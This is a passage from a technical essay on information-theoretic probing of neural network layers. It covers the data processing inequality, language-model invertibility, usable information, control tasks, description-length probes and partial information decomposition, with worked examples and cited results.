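A bound for one layer also applies to the layers before it, because of the data processing inequality. In symbols, for any function f,

I(Z; f(h)) ≤ I(Z; h).

Anyone who has h can calculate f(h) and apply the best probe for f(h) to the result, so the lowest loss achievable from h can't be higher than the lowest loss achievable from f(h). Here f can be the step from one complete layer to the next.

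Suppose that probes establish 0.30 bits at layer 5, 0.65 at layer 10 and 0.50 at layer 15, each time reading the vectors of all the tokens. Layer 5 must also carry at least 0.65 bits, since layer 10 got its information from layer 5. The probe at layer 5 did worse because the information was harder to extract there. Layer 15 carries at least 0.50 bits, but we don't know whether it lost any of the 0.65.

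The inequality limits how much information a later layer can carry about the input, but doesn't guarantee that it carries any. Suppose layer 10 holds one bit about tense and one bit about number, and layer 11 keeps only the number. If the two features are independent, layer 10 carries 1 bit about tense, and layer 11 carries 1 bit about layer 10 but none about tense. So the Xerox principle has no counterpart for positive amounts of information, and someone who wants to know whether layer 11 carries information about tense has to probe layer 11.

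Subtracting one probe's result from another's is also risky, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. If the activation determines which word it belongs to, it must carry at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector does. But the probes had a lower loss with fastText in six of eleven languages. In Basque, for example, the loss was 0.29 bits with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the probes having too little data to make full use of BERT's activations.

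### If every layer carries the same amount

The inequality leads to the main objection to using mutual information for this purpose. A network calculates every layer from the input text X, so no layer can carry more about a concept than the text does. If the network is also invertible, meaning that one could in principle recover the text from a layer's activations, then the text is a function of the activations and the inequality applies in the other direction too. Pimentel and colleagues put the two steps together, with h⁻¹ for the function that recovers the text:

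I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; h(X)) ≥ I(Z; h⁻¹(h(X))) = I(Z; X).

The input to an invertible network can be recovered from any layer, so every layer carries exactly as much information about every concept as the raw text does.

This makes the 0.65 bits established earlier look much less interesting. The text of a sentence nearly always determines its tense, so H(Z | X) is about zero, and in an invertible network H(Z | h) is also about zero at every layer. Nearly all of the probe's 0.35-bit loss is therefore probe error, and 0.65 bits is a correct lower bound on information we already knew to be about 1 bit. An invertible network with random weights would also carry about 1 bit.

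Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They say we would learn about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the activations. With perfect probes, for example, BERT's advantage over fastText would measure how much the rest of a sentence helps determine a word's part of speech, which is a fact about English or Basque. They suggest researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, though they don't define ease of extraction themselves.

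One reply to the argument that later layers can't add information is that nobody has a perfect probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the argument applies in practice only if the probe matches the true probabilities. It proposes a Bayesian version of mutual information for an observer with limited data. This version doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so a later layer can score higher than an earlier one.

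The objection is also weaker when the signal is only part of a layer. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "She" can't depend on whether the next word is "walks" or "walked", so mutual information can show where in the sentence the tense becomes available. A single unit or a decision region can carry much less information than the whole activation, since neither determines the text.

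### Are language models really invertible?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences give the same activations. They argued briefly that a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. But this shows only that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own. It doesn't rule out a network that gives every sentence the same vector.

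The assumption now has much better support. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design that GPT models use. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) They assume:

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- internal functions that are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness;
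- initial weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability 1 over the initial weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token, both before and after training.

For any two prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1. A step of gradient descent can't turn a region of weights with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't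 make the two vectors equal either. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The smoothness assumption is realistic, since all 18 surveyed models use activation functions that satisfy it. The theorem as stated doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. The theorem covers ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, but large models usually train with more elaborate optimisers. Exceptions are also easy to build by hand, for instance by giving two words the same embedding.

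The paper also reports a search for collisions in trained models. It used 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and found no collisions among the last-token vectors of about 5 billion pairs. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The nearest neighbours at the last layer were typically pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. A harsher test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and also found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

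Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text by working through the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from one layer of GPT-2 Small, including some random strings of tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work.

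This is consistent with the common observation that parts of a transformer discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that components such as normalisation layers map different vectors to the same output, so a transformer isn't invertible for arbitrary inputs. It can still be invertible for the inputs it actually receives.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. The last-token vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65536 different values. Each token in a prompt comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000 and can add up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible vectors. Some of those prompts must therefore produce the same vector, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. But nearly all of the possible prompts are gibberish,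 and the limit is irrelevant to a short sentence like "She walked home".

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. That seems right for concepts that the text determines, at least for prompts of ordinary length. It also means that Pimentel and colleagues' objection holds to a very good approximation for such concepts in most current language models.

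### When mutual information is infinite

The mutual information between an activation and a yes-or-no concept is at most 1 bit. That limit does not apply to the mutual information between an activation and the whole input. For text, this quantity is still finite because text comes in discrete tokens, and in an invertible model it equals the entropy of the text. For an input that varies continuously, such as an image or a sound, it can be infinite.

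McAllester and Stratos note that the mutual information between two continuous quantities is the least upper bound of the mutual information we get after dividing each quantity into bins. Suppose an image's average brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit's value is exactly x. If we divide both ranges in half and know which half the unit's value is in, we also know which half the brightness is in, which is 1 bit. Four equal bins give 2 bits, 1,024 give 10, and 2ᵏ give k. Since k can be as large as we like, the mutual information is infinite.

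Any unit that the input determines, and that varies continuously over some range, carries infinitely many bits about the input, because dividing that range into finer bins increases the number of bits without limit. A network that kept only an image's average brightness would therefore carry as many bits about the image as one that kept every pixel.

Adding noise makes the figure finite, but the figure then depends on the noise. If the unit's value and the noise both follow a normal distribution, the mutual information is

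½ log₂(1 + variance of the value / variance of the noise).

The information is about 3.3 bits if the noise has a tenth of the unit's standard deviation, and about 6.6 bits if it has a hundredth. Rounding the brightness unit to two decimal places also leaves about 6.6 bits, and rounding it to three leaves about 10. Real networks round their activations, so the true figure is finite, but it depends partly on the number format.

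With a fixed amount of noise, the result also changes when a researcher multiplies a unit's activation by ten and divides it by ten in the next layer, even though the network's behaviour stays the same. Adding noise therefore removes one of the advantages of mutual information, which is that it doesn't depend on how the network encodes the information.

Noise can reduce the information about a yes-or-no concept too, by making nearby activations hard to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, so noise of length 0.01 could make some prompts hard to distinguish at the first layer but hardly any at the last. Measured with this noise, the last layer could carry more information than the first. This wouldn't violate the data processing inequality, because the noise affects only the researcher's readings and later layers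 still receive the exact values. But the wider gaps may only mean that later layers contain larger numbers.

### The limit on certifying large amounts

Even when the true value is finite, a sample can certify only so much of it. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the population. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method returns no more than

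2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time. This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and a million at most about 47. Certifying 100 bits would take around 90 trillion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts the point the other way round: the sample has to grow exponentially with the amount of information.

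We can learn little from a sample about how many different values it could have contained. Suppose a thousand randomly chosen texts are all different. They may come from an unlimited population, but a population of only 100 million equally likely texts would almost always give a thousand different ones too. That smaller population has an entropy of about 26.6 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that must give a valid lower bound for both populations therefore can't establish more than about 26.6 bits from this sample.

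The limit matters when the true value may be hundreds of bits, for example when measuring how much information an activation carries about the whole text. It doesn't affect a probe for tense, because there is at most 1 bit to certify.

McAllester and Stratos show that one can still estimate large values, though without a guarantee. They train one model to predict a text on its own and another to predict it from a related text, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. On artificial data with a true value of 106 nats, their method estimated 104, while methods designed to give lower bounds returned between 5 and 62. It also estimated that English sentences and their German translations share about 55 bits. But each loss includes its model's own error, so the difference can be too high or too low. When they shuffled the translations so that the pairs were unrelated, the estimate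 was −2.6 bits instead of zero.

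## How can a measure count only the information that a simple predictor can extract?

In an invertible network, every layer has the same mutual information with a given concept, because mutual information assumes a predictor that can undo any encoding. To distinguish between layers, a measure has to limit the predictor. Usable information does this by counting only what the best predictor in a family specified by the researcher can extract.

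### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors, each of which turns an activation into a probability for every label. V might contain all linear probes, or all neural networks of a certain size. If q stands for a member of V, then

H_V(Z | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ q(z | h) that any q in V can achieve,

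H_V(Z) = the lowest average loss that any q in V can achieve without seeing the activation,

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

The last line is the usable information. The family V must meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V gives certain probabilities for some activation, V must also contain a predictor that gives those same probabilities for every activation. Otherwise, access to the activation could make the predictions worse. Linear probes meet this condition because setting all of a probe's weights to zero leaves only its constant term.

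For linear probes, H_V(Z) is the ordinary entropy H(Z), so the usable information is H(Z) minus the lowest loss of any linear probe. If the tense probe with a loss of 0.35 bits is the best linear probe, then linear probes can use exactly 0.65 bits of information at this layer. They may be able to use 0.9 bits at another layer.

If the family of predictors V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains.

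### Two bits that differ

Suppose that layer 10 of a network has one unit that is on when the subject is plural and another that is on when the verb is plural. The concept is "contains an agreement error", which is true when the two units differ. The four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| | Subject unit | Verb unit | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog was barking" | 0 | 0 | no |
| "The dogs was barking" | 1 | 0 | yes |
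| "The dog were barking" | 0 | 1 | yes |
| "The dogs were barking" | 1 | 1 | no |

The two units together determine whether there is an error, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with the concept. As with the concept "has both features or neither", a linear probe can't extract any of this information. Its score is w₁ × subject + w₂ × verb + c, and a higher score means a higher probability of an error. The two sentences with errors score w₁ + c and w₂ + c, and the two without score c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the probe can't raise the scores of the sentences with errors without raising the others by the same total. A confident wrong prediction increases the loss more than an equally confident right one reduces it, so the probe does best by setting both weights to zero and giving every sentence a 50% probability of error. Its loss is then 1 bit, and the usable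 information is 0 bits.

Layer 11 can compute the answer in a few simple steps. One unit subtracts the verb unit from the subject unit and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Another unit does the reverse, and a third adds the two outputs. This third unit is on exactly when the sentence contains an error. A linear probe that gives this unit a large enough weight can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

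The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, but processing raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, so usable information violates the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because deep networks are meant to compute features that make prediction easier.

### What usable information keeps and loses

Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the activation and the concept are independent. But zero usable information doesn't imply independence, as the agreement example shows. Enlarging the family cannot raise H_V(Z | h), so usable information cannot fall as long as H_V(Z) stays the same.

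A weaker version of the data processing inequality still holds. A processing step can't increase the usable information if a predictor in V could have carried out that step itself. For example, a layer that only multiplies the activations by a matrix can't increase the information usable by a linear probe, because the probe could have included the matrix in its weights. If the matrix is invertible, such as one that shuffles, rotates or rescales the units, the usable information stays exactly the same.

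Usable information also isn't symmetric. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the concept is "the unit is not zero". A linear probe extracts 0 bits about the concept from the unit, because the concept is present at both extremes and absent in the middle. A linear probe that predicts the unit from the concept extracts about 0.92 bits, which is all of their mutual information. This partly answers Cohen and Meskin's complaint that mutual information is symmetric. But the asymmetry only concerns which prediction is easier, and that needn't match what an activation is about.

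*Interpretive Efficiency* (Katende, 2025) keeps the data processing inequality. It proposes a score for how much task-relevant information reaches an interpreter through a chosen representation, and makes it an axiom that no permitted processing of the representation can raise the score. If the step from layer 10 to layer 11 counts as permitted, the score can't be higher at layer 11 than at layer 10. This seems right if the goal is to stop researchers from inflating a score by processing the data afterwards, but it is wrong if the goal is to credit the network for working out whether the subject and verb agree.

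Unlike mutual information, usable information can be estimated from above as well as from below. Xu and colleagues prove that with N samples, the estimate is off by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here B is the largest size that the logarithm of any predicted probability can have, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. The guarantee is loose. If no predicted probability is below 1%, then with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence the second term alone is about 0.36 bits. Still, with enough data a researcher can show that an activation offers linear probes almost nothing about a concept.

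### Random labels

A flexible probe may do well because it has learned the task from its training data, using little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. They took a corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at the same frequencies as the real tags. "Dog" might become a preposition, and would then be one in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising the tag of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

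They used the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has an embedding layer and two layers above it:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network predicts nonsense tags almost as well as real ones, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags probably come more from the probe than from ELMo. It also made some mistakes that the linear probe mostly avoided. For example, it often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it had combined separate clues for "plural" and "proper noun". Dropout, the most popular method for constraining probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

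The simplest probe isn't always enough, however. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a neural network was right 92.3% of the time and a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) 89.0%. ELMo apparently holds some information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe can't extract. But the network did slightly better on the control version of the task, with 93.0%.

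Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike language. A control task gives "love" the same random tag in every sentence, although its real tag depends on the sentence. The ideal predictor for a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem when it probed a model with prompts. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its result on real ones. By this standard it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite.

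A random tag is still a function of the word, and the activation carries information about the word. A high control score therefore reflects both the probe's ability to look up each word's tag and how easily the word can be identified from the activation, and selectivity doesn't separate the two.

Control tasks are still a standard check. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the usual baseline for a probe's accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, which gives each distinct word a random tag. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adapts the idea to a newer kind of probe, which takes the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts and applies it unchanged to other prompts. Such a probe isn't trained on the data it classifies, so memorisation matters less. The paper compares its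 scores with those from shuffled labels and from random directions in activation space. The two controls had similar average scores but differed more in their spread, so the paper measures each result against the spread of the control. Selectivity ignores this spread because it only subtracts one accuracy from another.

### Charging for the probe

One can also penalize complicated probes directly instead of comparing probes with a baseline. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a probe, each label would take −log₂ q(z | h) bits, which is the probe's loss on that label. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must get it to him somehow, which takes additional bits.

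One way is to send the probe's weights. In the variational code, each weight has a probability distribution β instead of an exact value, and Alice and Bob have agreed on a prior distribution α in advance. The total cost is

KL(β ‖ α) + the average total loss of probes drawn from β,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weight that needn't be precise can stay close to the prior, and it then costs few bits.

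The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice first sends a small block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on this block, and she uses the probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose 1,000 sentences are labeled by whether they are in the past tense, and half of them are. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. If a probe trained on these already has a loss of 0.35 bits per label, the other 900 take 315 bits, for a total of 415. Now suppose that at another layer the loss is 0.8 bits per label until the probe has been trained on 500 labels, and 0.35 after that. The total is then 100 + 320 + 175, or 595 bits. The final probes have the same loss, but learning to extract the information was harder at the second of these layers.

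Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a larger probe, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online codes are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

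At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to send. When Voita and Titov tried ten different probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the codes for the real tags were shorter in all ten. Codelength was also more stable across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% at the first layer and 97.31% at the second, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, but the first layer's code was always clearly shorter.

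Description length can also help to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted part-of-speech tags with 97.8% accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the weights above the embedding layer with random ones, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The result was less clear for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). At the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55,000 against 65,000). The two codes usually agree, but a small difference in either is not reliable evidence.

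Description length depends on the size of the dataset. With more labels, the bits Alice uses to describe the probe are divided among more of them, and if training finds the best probe in the family, the total number of bits per label approaches H_V(Z | h). Usable information therefore measures how well a family of probes can predict a concept given enough data, while description length also reflects how much data or how complex a probe that prediction requires. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Someone with only fifty labelled examples of a rare behaviour, for instance, should care a great deal about how fast a probe learns. Researchers still use description-length probes, for example as one of the tools in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

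### What a layer adds to the words

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for part of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that the first layer might do better only because it makes the word itself easier to identify, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

Researchers often allow for this by subtracting the result of a baseline, such as a probe that sees only the word's embedding. But subtraction can undervalue an activation. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes a sentence in which the baseline tags three quarters of the words correctly but misses "record", which can be a noun or a verb. If an activation encodes the part of speech only of words with an unusual tag, a probe on it tags only a quarter of the words correctly. Subtraction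 then gives −50 points, even though the activation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both the baseline and the activation, and then subtracting the result for the baseline alone. In the example, this gives +25 points. With B for the baseline, and loss as the measure of performance, the method estimates

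I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h).

This resembles the role of *k* in Dretske's definition: it measures what a signal adds for a receiver who already has B.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods with linear probes on RoBERTa, a transformer with an embedding layer and twelve layers above it. From the losses they report, one can calculate how many bits each layer offers about a word's part of speech, using 17 tags:

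| Layer | Subtracting the baseline | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the usable information falls by a fifth when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditional probing. So the later layers seem to keep what the context adds about the part of speech, and mainly make it harder to extract what the probe could have learned from the word alone. In ELMo, conditioning on the embedding halved the gap between the layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so Hewitt and Liang's suggestion explains about half of the gap.

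Conditioning doesn't always change the results much. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the drop between layers 4 and 12 was 14% without conditioning and 10% with it. For names and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same conditional quantity to compare representations, by measuring how much information one gives a limited predictor beyond what another already provides.

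### Do accurate probes track the concept?

None of these measures requires the predictor to respond to the concept itself. If the presence of a field predicts the presence of a horse, and a predictor in the family can detect fields, the measure counts that as usable information about horses. Control tasks don't detect this problem, because random labels remove the correlation with fields along with all the others. Devbunova's evaluation probe, which turned out to respond to the layout of prompts, would easily have passed a control task.

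Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how serious the problem is in ResNet50, a network that classifies images. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then searched for images without the object that this probe wrongly classified as having it, and used 50 of them as the positive examples for training a substitute probe. The substitute was therefore trained without any images of the object. They tested both probes on real examples.

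The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the substitutes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two probes also read similar directions in activation space, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical). By comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations.

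Some of the resemblance was inevitable, because the substitute was trained on images that the standard probe selected. Some of the images that the standard probe mistook for the concept may also have shown something closely related, such as a donkey for "horse", rather than just background. And the gap between the probes is wider than the percentages suggest. For a balanced concept, 81% accuracy establishes about 0.30 bits and 74% about 0.17, so the substitutes lost over two fifths of the information. But the experiment shows that a probe can get most of the way to a standard score without training on any images of horses. A researcher who reports usable information about "horse" should therefore also test the probe on horses in unusual places and on fields without horses.

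The study also found that probes that took account of the object's location in the image, or that ignored shifts in its position, generally followed the intended concept more closely. Restricting the family of probes can help with spurious correlations if the restriction reflects something true about the concept. Making the probe simpler isn't enough, since all of these probes were linear.

### Who chooses the predictors?

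The main objection to usable information is that the answer depends on the family, and the researcher chooses the family. Even "a linear probe" isn't specific enough. In the agreement example, a linear probe that only answers yes or no can be right about three of the four kinds of sentence, by answering "error" unless both units are off. If we then work out how often each answer is correct, the answers turn out to carry 0.31 bits, although the best linear probe with its own probabilities extracted none:

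| Predictors allowed | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, using its own probabilities | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear, yes-or-no answers with probabilities worked out afterwards | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Small neural network | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All six figures are correct. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies usable information to problems outside the study of activations, accordingly calls it "observer-relative".

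Xu and colleagues see this as a strength, since every estimate of information relies on assumptions and theirs are explicit. Hewitt and colleagues go further and treat the family of predictors as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept. If linear probes can extract 1 bit from layer 11, then the concept lies along a direction there, which could easily have been false. On this view, a small family is preferable because success with it is more surprising. This works well for positive results, but a negative result from a linear probe refutes only the hypothesis that the encoding is linear. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that anyone who uses a linear decoder has assumed what counts as a usable format.

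Hewitt considers the objection that a network would seem to contain more information whenever someone invents a better way to extract it. One of his two replies is to accept this, because how much information a network contains depends partly on who is trying to extract it. The other is that the better method existed before anyone thought of it, so each result is only a lower bound on the information in the network. This second reply is risky for a defender of usable information. If every possible method counts, the results are lower bounds on mutual information, which is the same at every layer of an invertible network. To avoid this, one still has to decide which methods are too difficult to count.

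A researcher can also report results for more than one family. Hewitt and colleagues mention a proposal by Pimentel and others to measure several points along a scale of complexity, giving a curve instead of a single number. For the agreement concept, the curve for layer 10 would start at zero and rise to 1 bit as the probes became more flexible, while the curve for layer 11 would be at 1 bit throughout. The curves would show that both layers contain the information but that it is easier to extract from layer 11. The researcher must still decide how to measure complexity, such as by the number of hidden units, the size of the weights or the number of bits needed to send the probe. A different choice could reverse the ranking of two layers. But if one layer is ahead at every point on several such scales, the choice of family is unlikely to explain the result.

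The family could also be the set of functions that the network's later layers can compute, which is a natural choice if the question is what those layers can do with an activation. Each unit in the next layer of a typical network starts by taking a weighted sum of the units before it, which is a good reason to be interested in linear probes. But the whole next layer can compute more than a single weighted sum, as the agreement example shows, and the layers after it can compute still more. A family that matches all of them may be so powerful that every early layer scores close to the maximum.

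One can narrow the family of predictors by using the later layers' own weights. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Cao and others that defines the family through the network's own weights. This brings the measure closer to what the later layers can extract, but it can break the condition of optional ignorance. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a neural network whose first layer is frozen with random weights. That layer mixes the baseline and the activation, so the rest of the predictor can't ignore one and use the other. Conditional usable information is then no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

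The choice of predictor family is easiest when somebody intends to build the predictor. Suppose a company wants to monitor every token its model produces, but has the compute for only a linear classifier at one layer. It can decide where to put the monitor by comparing how much usable information linear probes can extract at each layer. Whether a larger network could extract more doesn't matter for this decision.

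## How much do activations carry about combinations of concepts?

Researchers usually probe for one concept at a time, but separate results for tense and number don't settle how much an activation carries about the pair. The chain rule for mutual information shows what is missing:

I(Z₁, Z₂; h) = I(Z₁; h) + I(Z₂; h | Z₁).

If Z₁ is tense and Z₂ is number, the last term is the information the activation adds about number for someone who already knows the tense. It is an average of two mutual informations, one for past-tense sentences and one for the rest, so it can't be negative. The activation therefore carries at least as much information about the pair as about tense. Swapping the two concepts shows the same for number. If probes establish 0.65 bits about tense and 0.40 bits about number, the activation carries at least 0.65 bits about the pair.

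This is a graded form of the Conjunction principle, and it avoids the shrinkage that Dretske found with thresholds below 1. But it applies to the pair, which has four possible values, and not to the yes-or-no label "past and plural". Suppose the four kinds of sentence are equally common and a unit behaves like this:

| Kind of sentence | How often the unit is on |
|---|---|
| Past, singular | always |
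| Past, plural | half the time |
| Not past, singular | half the time |
| Not past, plural | never |

Three quarters of the sentences that turn the unit on are in the past tense, and three quarters are singular, so the unit carries 0.19 bits about each concept. It carries 0.5 bits about the two together. But a quarter of the sentences are both past and plural whether the unit is on or off, so it carries no information about whether a sentence is both. A researcher interested in that combination has to probe for it directly.

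### Why the amounts don't add

The information about a pair can be smaller or larger than the sum for its members. Rearranging the chain rule gives the difference:

I(Z₁, Z₂; h) − I(Z₁; h) − I(Z₂; h) = I(Z₁; Z₂ | h) − I(Z₁; Z₂).

Suppose a dataset contains only news reports, which are past and plural, and captions, which are neither. A unit that is on for the past tense carries 1 bit about tense and 1 bit about number, but only 1 bit about the pair, because tense determines number in this dataset. This overlap is called redundancy. The agreement unit shows synergy, because it carries nothing about either concept alone but 1 bit about the pair.

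If the two concepts are independent, I(Z₁; Z₂) is zero and the difference can't be negative. A researcher with lower bounds for several independent concepts can therefore add those bounds to get a lower bound for the combination.

### Splitting the total

When the sum equals the information about the pair, there may be no redundancy and no synergy, or equal amounts of both that cancel. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate them. It divides what several *sources* tell us about a *target*. Here the sources are tense and number and the target is the activation, though researchers often take units as the sources and a concept as the target. With R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for what only one source supplies, and S for synergy,

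I(Z₁; h) = R + U₁

I(Z₂; h) = R + U₂

I(Z₁, Z₂; h) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

There are three equations and four unknowns. They fix R − S but neither R nor S, so the decomposition needs a further definition, usually of redundancy. Williams and Beer proposed axioms for it:

- The order of the sources makes no difference.
- The redundancy of a single source is just its mutual information with the target.
- Adding a source can't increase what all the sources share, and leaves it unchanged if the new source already contains one of the others.

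Many definitions satisfy these axioms. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

Much of the dispute concerns a simple case in which an activation has one unit for tense and another for number, and the two concepts are independent. Each concept supplies 1 bit and the pair supplies 2, so R = S. Most people would say both are zero. Williams and Beer's own measure assigns 1 bit to each, although each unit responds to a different concept. Critics responded with the *independent identity property*, under which two independent sources share no information about a target that merely copies them.

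### Axioms that can't all hold

Mutual information is never negative, obeys the chain rule, and stays the same when we relabel a variable's values. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no partial information decomposition can keep all three properties for its parts.

The counterexample needs only two units. Tense and number are independent and equally balanced, and the target consists of a tense unit and the agreement unit. The chain rule for redundancy requires the information that the two concepts share about both units to equal the information they share about one unit, plus the information they share about the other once the first is known.

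1. Start with the tense unit. Number carries no information about it, so the concepts share nothing. Once we know the tense unit, the concept of tense can tell us nothing more, so again they share nothing. The total is 0 bits.
2. Start with the agreement unit. Neither concept alone carries information about it, so they share nothing. But once we know whether tense and number agree, each determines the other, so both supply the same full bit about the tense unit. The total is 1 bit.

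The target is the same, and only the order in which we list its units differs. Any two of the properties can hold together, but not all three.

A related proof covers three or more sources. Suppose the sources are tense, number and agreement, and the target is an activation that records all three. Each source supplies 1 bit, but the activation contains only 2 bits, since any two sources determine the third. If no part of the decomposition is negative, some sources must share information. Yet every pair is independent, and the activation is a relabelled copy of any pair, so the independent identity property implies that no pair shares information. Non-negativity, invariance under relabelling and the independent identity property are therefore incompatible too.

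All seven measures that Matthias and colleagues compare are invariant under relabelling, and they differ in what they give up:

| Measure | No negative parts | Chain rule for parts | Independent identity | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min (Williams and Beer) | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | no | yes | no |
| I_red | yes | no | yes | no |
| I_sx | no | yes | no | yes |
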